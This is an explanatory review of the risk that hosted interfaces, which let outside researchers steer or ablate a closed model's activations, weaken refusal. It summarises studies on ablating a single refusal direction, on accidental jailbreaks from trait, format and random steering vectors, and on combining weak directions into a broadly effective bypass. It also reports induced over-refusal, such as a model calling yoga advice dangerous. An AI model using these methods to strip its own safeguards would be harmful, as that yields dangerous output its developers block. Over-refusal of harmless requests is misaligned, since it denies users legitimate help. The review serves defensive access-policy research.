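# Safety-bypass risk from letting outside users steer and ablate AI model activations

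## Activations, steering and ablation, and how outsiders reach them

Activation steering and ablation change a large language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes while processing text, without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Researchers use them to find out what those numbers represent. The same edits can weaken refusal, a model's trained behaviour of declining requests that its developer classes as harmful, and experiments have shown that ablation can remove it almost entirely. A developer that lets outsiders edit these numbers for research may therefore also give them a safety bypass, a way to obtain output that the model's safeguards exist to prevent.

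The problem mostly affects closed models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and edit it on their own hardware. The developers of many of the most capable models keep the weights (the learned numbers that define a model) on their own servers. Outsiders who want to study the internals of such a model need a research interface, a hosted service that runs the model for them without giving them access to the weights.

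### From tokens to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first looks up a list of numbers for each token. These lists then pass through a series of layers, often dozens, and each layer computes new lists from the previous layer's output. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation. In a large model, it contains thousands of numbers.

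Much of the computation inside a layer consists of multiplying the incoming activation h by a matrix of weights W, then adding a fixed list of numbers b, called the bias. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes this as Wh + b. The model applies non-linear functions between these steps, and a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

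An activation with two entries is a point on a sheet of paper, and one with thousands of entries is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space tracks a concept if activations tend to lie further along it when the text contains more of the concept. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single activation as lying "more or less far along thousands of directions" at once, so one list of numbers can carry topic, tense, sentiment and register together. Researchers call such a direction a feature once an interpretability tool has found it and someone has given it a readable label. A well-known feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet tracked the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model write about the bridge.

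The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. It has roots in work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly equal to the step from "man" to "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 2 new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They also found that much of this literature assumes the hypothesis to justify its tools without testing it.

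They hold that a claim about a direction means something only for a stated model, a stated place in that model, a stated definition of the concept and a stated dataset. One of their cases is a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Simple classifiers that tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone were right 62–75% of the time. The same kind of classifier reached 99% when trained to tell "my stone" from "your stone", so the information was there in a linear form, but under a different description. Other concepts do not fit a straight line, such as the days of the week, which several language models lay out in a circle.

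Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a linear classifier can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. Theoretical work from 2024 connects the two claims, but its proofs cover only a model's last layer. In other layers, a researcher who has found a direction that correlates with a concept still has to edit the activations to learn whether the model uses that direction.

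### The two edits

Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation as the model computed it, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets how hard to push. A negative α pushes the opposite way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along one direction:

h' = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because u has length one, h·u is how far h lies along u.

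Suppose that u tracks formality, with u = (1, 0), and that the activation is h = (3, 4). The formality reading is h·u = 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. Adding 2u gives (5, 4) and raises the reading to 5. Ablating u subtracts 3u and gives (0, 4). Neither edit changes the 4, which might encode something unrelated. Directions in a real model seldom align with a single entry. With u = (0.8, 0.6), which also has length one, the reading is 4.8 and ablation gives (−0.84, 1.12), so both entries change even though ablation removes only the part of h along u.

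Steering moves every activation by the same amount, so the gaps between activations stay the same. With the original u, the first token's reading goes from 3 to 5, and a second token's goes from 7 to 9. Ablation sets both readings to 0, so later layers lose whatever distinction between formal and informal tokens that direction carried. Replacing u with −u reverses the effect of steering but does not change the effect of ablation. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) relies on ablation's being unaffected to rule out the possibility that the sign was chosen to get a desired result.

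*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) reports an experiment that steered a model towards formal or informal writing in nine languages, including Amharic and Georgian, which were not used to derive the steering features. The steering sometimes changed the language of the output as well. About 90% of outputs stayed in the intended language, and most of the rest switched to English. This switch was more common when the model was steered towards informal writing, apparently because its representation of informality is based heavily on English.

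Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. In examples from *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (2024), a strong push towards formality produced a sentence that kept repeating "having", and a strong push towards informality produced a string of "kinda". Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off between steering and coherence on two open-weight models. As α moved away from zero, the model's preference for the target concept at first changed roughly in proportion, then levelled off. Its ability to write coherent, on-task text was highest near zero and declined with stronger edits in either direction. They hypothesise that training keeps activations within a region that the later layers can handle, and that a large edit pushes them out of it. This fits their curves well, but they do not claim to have mapped the region.

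Because almost any large disturbance changes a model's output, steering and ablation experiments need controls. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes always choosing the top-scoring token, which removes chance from the output, and using a run with α set to zero as a baseline. For ablation, the natural control is to remove a random direction. *Nine Emotion Centroids* reports that removing a direction for emotional valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a text is) made three models worse at classifying sentiment. Removing random directions of the same size did not, so the loss was specific to the valence direction. Steering gives matching evidence for a closely related concept. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), adding increasingly negative multiples of a sentiment direction made a model's completions steadily gloomier but left them mostly coherent.

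Both edits last for one run and leave the weights unchanged, so *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) describes the model being steered as "frozen". Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains the model further on new examples. This alters W and sometimes b, and the change persists until someone reverses it. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains a small add-on that the operator stores and loads with the model.

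Steering is mathematically closer to changing a model's weights than it sounds. Xu and colleagues point out that adding αv after a step Wh + b has the same effect as replacing the bias b with b + αv for the duration of the run, and in their tests steering, LoRA and direct weight changes produced curves of much the same shape. For whoever hosts the model, the difference is still large. Steering ends with the request, so the next user gets the unedited model. The host can also check the requested vector and strength before running anything, whereas the effect of a fine-tuning dataset is hard to tell until after training.

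### Refusal and the filters around it

Developers protect a model in at least two places, one of which is the model itself. They train it to decline harmful requests, and its refusals come from the same weights and activations as the rest of its behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists refusal, along with truthfulness and sentiment, among the behaviours that researchers have found represented as directions. Anything that edits activations can therefore, in principle, alter refusal.

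The other safeguards are filters around the model. An output classifier is a separate model that checks generated text and blocks harmful content, and a similar classifier can screen the prompt before the main model receives it. Steering the main model does not change the output classifier's weights or activations, so the classifier scores the finished text as it would any other. However, an activation probe is a small classifier that takes the main model's own activations as input, and an edit may change that input.

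A user who gets no answer may not be able to tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the exchange. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives this as one reason why testing only inputs and outputs is a poor way to study a system, since the tester cannot examine the filters apart from the rest. People who test models for dangerous capabilities therefore want to control each safeguard separately. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists two different forms of access: a "helpful-only" model, which never went through the training that produces refusal, and a switch that turns off the input and output classifiers. Both reduce the safeguards, but if the host leaves the output classifier on, it can still block answers from a helpful-only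 model or from a model whose refusal a user has ablated.

### Access without the weights

The case for hosting a model instead of releasing it goes back to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). A developer can let people use a model without giving them a file they can copy. Shevlane calls this structured access, a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with the system and from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it.

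Releasing only part of the file does not achieve the same thing. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found a substitute for the missing code online and had the whole system. A developer cannot take back weights it has released or stop recipients from passing them on. A developer that hosts the model can require a login, monitor use, cut off a user and withdraw a function that turns out to be dangerous.

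Steering fits poorly with structured access because it modifies the model, and half the scheme's purpose is to prevent unauthorised modification. Shevlane did allow for authorised changes made indirectly after the developer had vetted them, and for outside researchers to run interpretability analyses on a private model. Shevlane left open how deep those analyses could go before they revealed too much about how to rebuild the model.

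Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, proposed a "research API", a programming interface that would give each outside researcher the least access their project requires. They reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers to work out how much access that would be. They classify inspecting a model's internals and modifying them as separate permissions, and note that permission to modify need not include permission to inspect. A researcher can switch off part of a model and learn from the effect without seeing the values in that part. The core features they recommended were better information about models, output scores and sampling settings, stable versions, fine-tuning, and families of related models. They left out editing activations, although they identified it as a key requirement for many interpretability methods.

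Most writers on the subject sort access into three levels. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities of output tokens. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients (which training uses to adjust the weights), and the ability to fine-tune it.

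Researchers have not settled which of these grades applies to a hosted service that lets users edit activations but never download the weights. Casper and colleagues would call an extensive version of it "de facto white-box" access, which they class as a very light shade of grey. Charnock and colleagues class observing activations as grey-box access, and viewing and changing a model's internal states as white-box. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define all three grades by what an evaluator can query or see. They require full visibility of the weights for white-box access, so the same service would presumably count as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning, which can itself change how a model refuses, as grey-box access when the user supplies only the data.

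For safety bypass, it is more useful to divide access beyond black-box into read access (permission to observe activations) and write access (permission to change them). The software behind one hosted service for open-weight models has separate connections for the two, which Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, call "getters" and "setters". Read access mainly risks exposing the developer's secrets, since a user may be able to work out details of the model's design from its activations. It may also help someone plan an attack, but it doesn't change the model's behaviour. Write access lets a user interfere with refusal directly.

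A developer that grants some write access must decide which operations to offer and what results to return. The operations can range from a short menu of approved directions with a cap on α to any vector, at any strength, anywhere in the model. The developer can return generated text, or it can use an arrangement Shevlane described, in which the researcher uploads an analysis, the developer runs it on the model, and only the findings are returned. The risk of the same edit depends on what is returned, because a user who receives only an accuracy figure has no harmful text to take away.

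The remaining choice is who may use the interface. Shevlane suggested tiers of users, and Bucknall and Trager proposed "differentiated access", which would give more sensitive permissions only to researchers who have earned more trust. If several developers share one interface, they have to agree on these choices or let someone else make them. Shevlane suggested a central platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who could access what. Bucknall and Trager considered an independent body between developers and researchers, and warned that tiered access would raise hard questions about the criteria for each tier and what counts as research.

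## What experiments show about edited models and refusal

How tightly a host needs to restrict write access depends partly on how far an edit can weaken refusal and whether users can weaken it by accident. Researchers have tested both on open-weight chat models. They usually send the edited model a fixed list of harmful requests and record its attack success rate, the share of requests it answers instead of refusing.

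### Removing refusal on purpose

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave the first broad demonstration in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, and found a single direction that controlled refusal in each. Their main test used JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 harmful requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals, and a separate safety classifier marked many of the answers as unsafe. In one example, Llama-3 8B wrote a defamatory article about a US president that it had declined to write before the edit.

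Adding the direction had the opposite effect and made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. This suggests that ablation did not merely damage the models in some general way, because general damage would not explain why adding the same direction produces refusals.

Arditi and colleagues also compared the edit with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusal. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, another public list, and made the edit as a permanent change to the weights that is mathematically equivalent to ablation. On three Qwen models, the edit raised the attack success rate from 7–10% to 78–84%. It was about as effective as the strongest jailbreak in the comparison, which has to search for a new wording for every request.

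On Llama-2 models, the result depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text. The edited models answered 4–23% of the requests with the default system prompt and 61–80% without it. That prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found that its content alone did not seem to explain the gap. The host of a research interface can keep a system prompt in place whatever the user wants, but this simple safeguard would not have helped with the Qwen models, which answered about as many requests with their much shorter system prompt as without it.

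Ablating refusal left the models about as capable as before. Arditi and colleagues ran standard tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics on the edited and unedited versions. For the largest model in each family, no score on these tests changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where accuracy fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues did not find this drop surprising, because some of the test's questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

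Arditi and colleagues call their work an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents. It could represent "harm" or "danger", which then leads the model to refuse. They also warn that the result may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

### More than one kind of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm, such as a missing capability or a question too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted such cases into 11 categories and used three open-weight models to derive a separate direction for each.

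They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite ways. In the model they analysed most closely, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. A value of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so these are plainly different directions. But they are related, since two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would have a similarity very close to 0. The directions for the safety categories were also more similar to one another than to those for vague or impossible requests.

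When Joad and colleagues added these directions, the differences mostly disappeared, and each direction made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with much the same trade-off between the two. The directions still differed in how they made the model refuse. One might produce a policy statement and another a request for missing details. An analysis with sparse autoencoders (tools that break activations down into labelled features) suggested that this is because the categories share a core of refusal features and each adds some of its own.

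Ablation showed a clearer difference between categories. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals in the main safety categories, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of the time in categories such as incomplete requests and requests beyond its abilities. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly.

This corrects the 2024 paper's theory more than its practical lesson about safety bypass. Refusal as a whole has several components, but the refusals developers care about most still depend heavily on one direction. The correction matters more to a host that hopes to protect refusal by blocking edits along one known direction, because other directions partly overlap with it.

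### Steering for other purposes

Besides users who ablate refusal on purpose, a research interface has to deal with people who weaken it by accident while steering something unrelated. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited this risk in six models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters: Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5. They steered each model towards and away from traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then sent it the JailbreakBench requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates (fixed wording that discourages refusal).

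Li and colleagues report that steering raised attack success by up to 57% and lowered it by up to 50%. These are percentage points, since the paper defines the change as the rate with steering minus the rate without it. The distinction matters when the starting rate is low. Qwen2.5 14B answered 4% of the plain requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness, a rise of 38 points but about ten times as many requests. Combining the same steering with a template raised the rate to 80%.

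Most of the effects were much smaller. On plain requests, the average change in either direction, across all traits and strengths, was 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points depending on the model. With the jailbreak templates, the average reached 20.6 points in the most affected model. The largest shifts therefore mostly occurred when the user was also attempting a jailbreak.

A trait's name was a poor guide to how steering towards it affected attack success. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect from a more agreeable model. Steering towards coordination with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Steering towards opposition to LGBTQ rights also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so they were refusing more of everything rather than recognising harm better.

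Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible, but their averages for the Qwen family only partly support this. With one template, the mean change rose steadily with model size, from 3.3 points in the smallest model to 17.9 in the largest. With the other, the mean change peaked at 14 billion parameters and then fell. On plain requests, the largest of the four models changed least.

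In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where a developer steers its own model to make it more useful and attackers can only send it text. They tested Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 7B on 400 HarmBench requests. One steering vector pushed the models to write in JSON, a format for structured data, and another to refuse fewer harmless requests. They made both vectors from harmless data.

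Both vectors had their intended effects. JSON steering raised the share of correctly formatted answers on Llama-2 from 61% to 74%, but it also raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. The tradeoff was worse for the compliance vector, which reduced refusals of harmless requests on Llama-3 from 2% to 0% but increased answers to harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%.

Compliance steering uses benign data for a benign purpose, but its vector is built to make refusal less likely. The JSON result is therefore better evidence of accidental harm, because nothing in that task concerns safety.

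The paper's best-known figure, a jailbreak success rate above 80%, comes from combining steering with an attack. Xiong and colleagues used an automated attack that keeps rewriting a request until the model complies. On Llama-2, it succeeded 77% of the time without steering, 88.75% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering. Two weaker attacks succeeded 10% and 20% of the time without steering, and 14% and 26% with JSON steering. The researchers tried those on only 50 requests, so JSON steering added two and three answers, which could easily be chance. Compliance steering added five and seven more answers than no steering.

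### Random directions and harmless features

The vectors in these two studies had a purpose. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) instead added random vectors to the activations of models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They tested the edited models on JailbreakBench requests that the unedited models always refused.

Random steering raised the attack success rate from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. These figures come from the paper's February 2026 revision. The first version gave 2–27%, which some summaries still repeat. In the broadest test, the researchers combined 1,000 random directions with all 100 requests, at strengths chosen to leave general ability largely intact. Llama-3.1 8B complied in 4.6% of cases and Qwen2.5 7B in 3.8%. Stronger steering could raise compliance further. At the highest strength, 18% of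 random directions made Llama-3.1 8B comply with a single request about bomb-making.

The average combines very different rates for different kinds of request. Llama-3.1 8B complied with 13% of requests in the fraud category and 0.1% in the sexual content and economic harm categories.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, which a research interface might well let users choose from. On the single bomb-making request, features succeeded 1–4 percentage points more often than random directions. Over the full list of requests, the paper's text gives the same 4.6% success rate for both on Llama-3.1 8B, so there is little evidence that readable features are much more dangerous than random directions, but they are not safer either. Of the 1,000 features, 817 led the model to answer at least one harmful request. The number that led it to answer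 five or more is 353 in the paper's text but 668 in a caption.

The most effective features had labels for ordinary things such as grammar and lists, so a host that screened features by label would probably miss them. Screening by experiment would also be difficult, because even the most effective feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that worked in one category of harm often failed in another. A host could test a feature on a few dozen harmful requests, find nothing wrong and still miss a request on which it works.

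When the success rate is only a few per cent, someone studying grammar features with harmless text is unlikely to notice the effect, but someone who wants a particular harmful answer can keep trying features until one works. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that a user can combine several weak, request-specific directions into one that works much more widely. This raised the success rate on new requests from 5.7% to 63.4% on Falcon3 7B. On Llama-3.1 70B the rate reached 50.4%, about twice that of random directions, but on one large Qwen model the method did worse than random steering. The attacker did not need the weights, only the ability to add vectors and read the resulting text. A hosted interface might grant exactly these permissions, which makes this the paper's most directly relevant result for such interfaces.

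### Vectors that carry over bad training

Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) investigated whether steering can cause the same effect in a model that never had the bad training. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, made a vector from the difference between its activations and the original model's, and added that vector to the original model's activations.

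The experiments used two lists of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. An answer counted only if an automated judge found it both harmful and coherent. Each pair of percentages below gives the StrongREJECT result first and the HEx-PHI result second.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 / 0.3 | 11.5 / 21.7 | 18.2 / 27.0 |
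| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 / 0.0 | 13.4 / 26.3 | 19.8 / 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 / 0.0 | 19.8 / 28.7 | 23.3 / 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 / 4.3 | 21.7 / 32.7 | 57.5 / 62.0 |
| Gemma3 12B | 2.9 / 2.7 | 1.9 / 6.7 | 11.2 / 15.3 |
| Llama3.1 8B | 2.2 / 4.3 | 0.6 / 8.0 | 20.5 / 34.0 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every comparison. Vectors made from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations also raised the rate of harmful answers. Vectors made by fine-tuning on secure code did not produce comparable increases, so the content of the training examples affected the rate.

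Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it comes from. However, the steering in the table pushed activations several times as far as the average shift from fine-tuning, so the comparison is not quite equal. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, a push equal to that average shift produced harmful, coherent answers to only 0.3% of requests. A larger push raised the rate to 37%. The largest push reduced it to zero, but only 4 of the model's 313 answers passed the coherence check. A low attack success rate under strong steering may therefore mean that the model can no longer give coherent answers.

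The term "emergent misalignment" may also not fit this result. Cao and colleagues note that earlier work distinguished it from an ordinary jailbreak, since a misaligned model may still refuse direct requests for harm while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of direct requests, so the experiment is strong evidence that these vectors weaken refusal across many subjects, but weaker evidence that they give a model generally bad aims.

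Either way, the finding creates a difficulty for an interface that accepts vectors from users. A vector is only a list of numbers, so the host cannot tell from its format that it came from a model trained on insecure code.

### Does overlap with refusal explain the damage?

The simplest explanation for accidental weakening is that a steering vector may point partly away from refusal. Let r be the refusal direction, with length one. An activation h has a refusal reading of h·r, and steering with αv changes it to

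(h + αv)·r = h·r + α(v·r)

If v·r is negative, a positive α lowers the refusal reading, whatever the researcher meant v to do. Suppose r = (1, 0), h = (3, 4) and v = (−0.6, 0.8), where the second entry tracks the trait the researcher wants to increase. Steering with α = 2 raises the second entry from 4 to 5.6 but lowers the refusal reading from 3 to 1.8. Removing v's overlap with r gives (0, 0.8), which raises the trait by the same amount and leaves the refusal reading at 3.

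Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first compared each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction with its effect on attack success, using the template that gave the clearest results. In five of the six models, vectors pointing away from refusal raised attack success and those pointing towards refusal lowered it. Similarity accounted for 85–91% of the variation between vectors in those five models, but only 2% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B. The statistics reported for Qwen2.5 3B imply only about nine vectors, so each correlation rests on few points, although the pattern is strong and recurs in five models.

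They then removed the overlap from the vectors and steered again. The change in attack success shrank by 11–25% on average, depending on the model, so overlap was not the whole cause. For Qwen2.5 14B with one of the templates, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

Overlap with refusal directions predicts which vectors are dangerous. The experiment shows that overlap also causes some of the danger, but at least three-quarters of the danger remains when the overlap is removed. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal occupies several dimensions, so a vector cleared of one refusal direction may still disturb others, and that later layers may recreate the removed component. Work by Joad and colleagues makes the first suggestion plausible. In the abstract of their July 2026 version, Li and colleagues accordingly describe overlap with a refusal "subspace", where they earlier wrote of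 directions. Overlap may also be partly a marker for something else that the dangerous vectors share.

*The Rogue Scalpel* is harder to explain by overlap. Korznikov and colleagues found near-zero similarity between their harmful features and a known refusal direction. Random directions should have almost no overlap with it either. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Adding a random vector as long as the activation itself would therefore move the activation along the refusal direction by less than 2% of its length. If overlap were the cause, a vector that defeats refusal on one request should also tend to do so on others, but most of the features did not.

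Korznikov and colleagues propose instead that steering disrupts the earlier computation from which refusal develops. This resembles Xu and colleagues' idea that large edits push activations out of the region that later layers can handle. The damage would have to be selective, though, because steering at the strength used in the main test lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. That test may be less sensitive to small disturbances than refusal is.

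Xiong and colleagues compared the probabilities that the steered and unsteered models assigned to each successive token and found the largest differences in the first few. Those tokens often determine whether the model refuses, since an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal and one that opens with a JSON bracket usually does not. Steering a model toward a format could therefore weaken refusal even if the formatting vector had no overlap with the refusal direction.

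Steering also moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, about 60% of harmful requests crossed to the harmless side under either kind of steering. The mapping method keeps neighbouring points together but distorts larger distances, so the line between the two sides may not match any boundary the model uses. The result is suggestive evidence about how the model represents harm as much as about how it refuses.

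Cao and colleagues found that a few dimensions of their vectors accounted for most of the harmful effect. This makes a shared cause more likely, but it does not show that those dimensions correspond to refusal.

A vector's overlap with refusal is probably one of several reasons it weakens refusal, and how much overlap matters seems to depend on the vector. It explains much of the effect for vectors made for traits such as sycophancy, but very little for random directions. A host could measure a proposed vector's overlap with refusal and reject the worst cases, but a vector that passed could still weaken refusal.

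### Answering a request and causing harm

All these rates count answers that a judge considered harmful. They do not measure how many of those answers would help someone do harm, which could be far fewer.

The judges were mostly other language models. Li and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, and Korznikov and colleagues used Qwen3 8B. Xiong and colleagues used a classifier built for HarmBench, which checks that an answer is harmful and relevant to the request. Such judges make mistakes, but in the one human check reported for *The Rogue Scalpel*, people agreed with 94% of the judge's "unsafe" verdicts. Arditi and colleagues also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". That method can mistake an answer for a refusal, because some steered models open with a disclaimer and then comply. Arditi and colleagues added the safety classifier because they knew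 that phrase-matching was crude.

A response can be correctly judged "unsafe" and still contain very weak material. *The Rogue Scalpel* reproduces a scam email that a steered model wrote on request, a generic message about a tax refund with a blank for the victim's name and an obviously made-up phone number. This email counts as a full success in the attack success rate, just as accurate instructions for something much worse would.

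Cao and colleagues come closest to measuring how useful the harmful answers are. Models fine-tuned on insecure code tend to put unwanted code into their answers, which makes a harmful answer less practical. Harmful StrongREJECT answers from Qwen3.5 27B averaged 40 out of 100 for this unwanted content after fine-tuning and 11 under steering. The steered answers were easier to read and stayed closer to the question. These scores don't show whether the instructions would work, and a judge like GPT-4o-mini may not know enough chemistry or network security to tell.

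The indirect evidence is better for deliberate ablation, because it barely changed the models' general ability. If an edited model keeps its knowledge and stops refusing, its answers on a dangerous subject are probably about as good as its knowledge of that subject. Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the largest had limited knowledge of dangerous subjects. A developer's most capable closed model may know far more, so the same attack success rate could mean a much larger risk.

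However, no one can infer that risk directly from the published percentages. The models in these studies had at most 72 billion parameters and public weights. Closed models may have had different safety training, and some developers may have trained theirs to resist such edits. The test requests come from public lists that developers can use in training, and many are for things that are unpleasant but not especially dangerous. The models were also tested without an output classifier checking their answers.

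A more informative experiment would give an edited model tasks from a dangerous field and have specialists score its answers for accuracy and completeness. Comparing these scores with those of a helpful-only version of the same model would show how much the edit had reduced the model's ability. The experiment would also include people doing the same tasks with only a search engine, since an accurate answer adds little if the same information is already easy to find.

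## How much risk a hosted interface adds to existing means of misuse

Someone who gets a harmful answer from an edited model might have got an equally good one elsewhere. The marginal risk of a research interface is the harm people could do with it beyond what they could do without it. Attack success rates do not measure this, because they compare the edited model with the unedited model, not with other tools available to users.

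In simplified form:

marginal risk = n × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here n is the number of people who would attempt some harmful task, p₀ is each person's chance of succeeding with the best means they already have, p₁ is their chance once they can also use the interface, and H is the harm from one success. Suppose ten people make the attempt, and each has a 12% chance of succeeding with the interface. If they already had a 10% chance, the interface adds 0.2 expected successes. If they had a 1% chance, it adds 1.1, more than five times as many, although the interface is the same in both cases.

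The size of p₀ depends mainly on what people can do with open-weight models, ordinary prompting of closed models, and fine-tuning services.

### What people can already do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests both open-weight and closed models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. In it, AISI explains that refusal training is one of the few safeguards left once a developer releases a model's weights, and that people with the weights can often reverse it easily.

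Some open-weight models hardly need editing, because ablating refusal adds nothing when a model already complies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave offensive hacking tasks and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and it refused none of them. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not block requests for exploits (working attacks on software flaws) or for help with offensive operations.

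These models can also do real damage. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 turned public security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the security firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

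Prompting a closed model gives a person access to a more capable system, but the developer's safeguards make misuse harder. However, the security company Gray Swan found that protections against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Write access mostly saves effort for a user who already has a reliable jailbreak, but it could let a user whose jailbreaks keep failing get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give.

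A developer can also catch people who misuse a closed model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported accounts. The case shows that misuse happens through ordinary prompting. A hosted research interface would keep the advantage of detecting misuse over an open-weight model if the host recorded what users did.

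Fine-tuning services resemble activation editing more closely. A customer supplies training examples, and the developer trains and hosts the resulting model without handing over the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2023 showing that customers can use such services to remove a model's safety training. If a developer already sells fine-tuning for a model, letting outsiders edit its activations may therefore add little risk. But developers may have tightened their checks since 2023, and a developer can withhold fine-tuning from its most capable models. Steering also takes effect at once, whereas each fine-tuning attempt needs a training run. This speed makes it easier to exploit the weak, request-specific effects that Korznikov and colleagues found, because doing so takes many attempts.

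Reuel and colleagues list the effect of different forms of access on misuse as an open question, and call for research into how grey-box access could worsen vulnerabilities that already exist with black-box access. They note that people can use a closed model's ordinary outputs to train an imitation, then use the imitation to develop attacks that also work on the original. A fair estimate of an interface's marginal risk would count only what the interface adds to such methods.

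To measure this directly, researchers could give people of similar skill the same tasks and vary only their means: prompting a closed model, fine-tuning it, editing its activations, or using an edited open-weight model. Neither the experiments on weakened refusal nor the comparisons of open-weight and closed models do this, but the comparisons give some idea of p₀.

### The case that the added risk is small

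Anyone can already edit an open-weight model, and the best ones are only months behind the best closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better.

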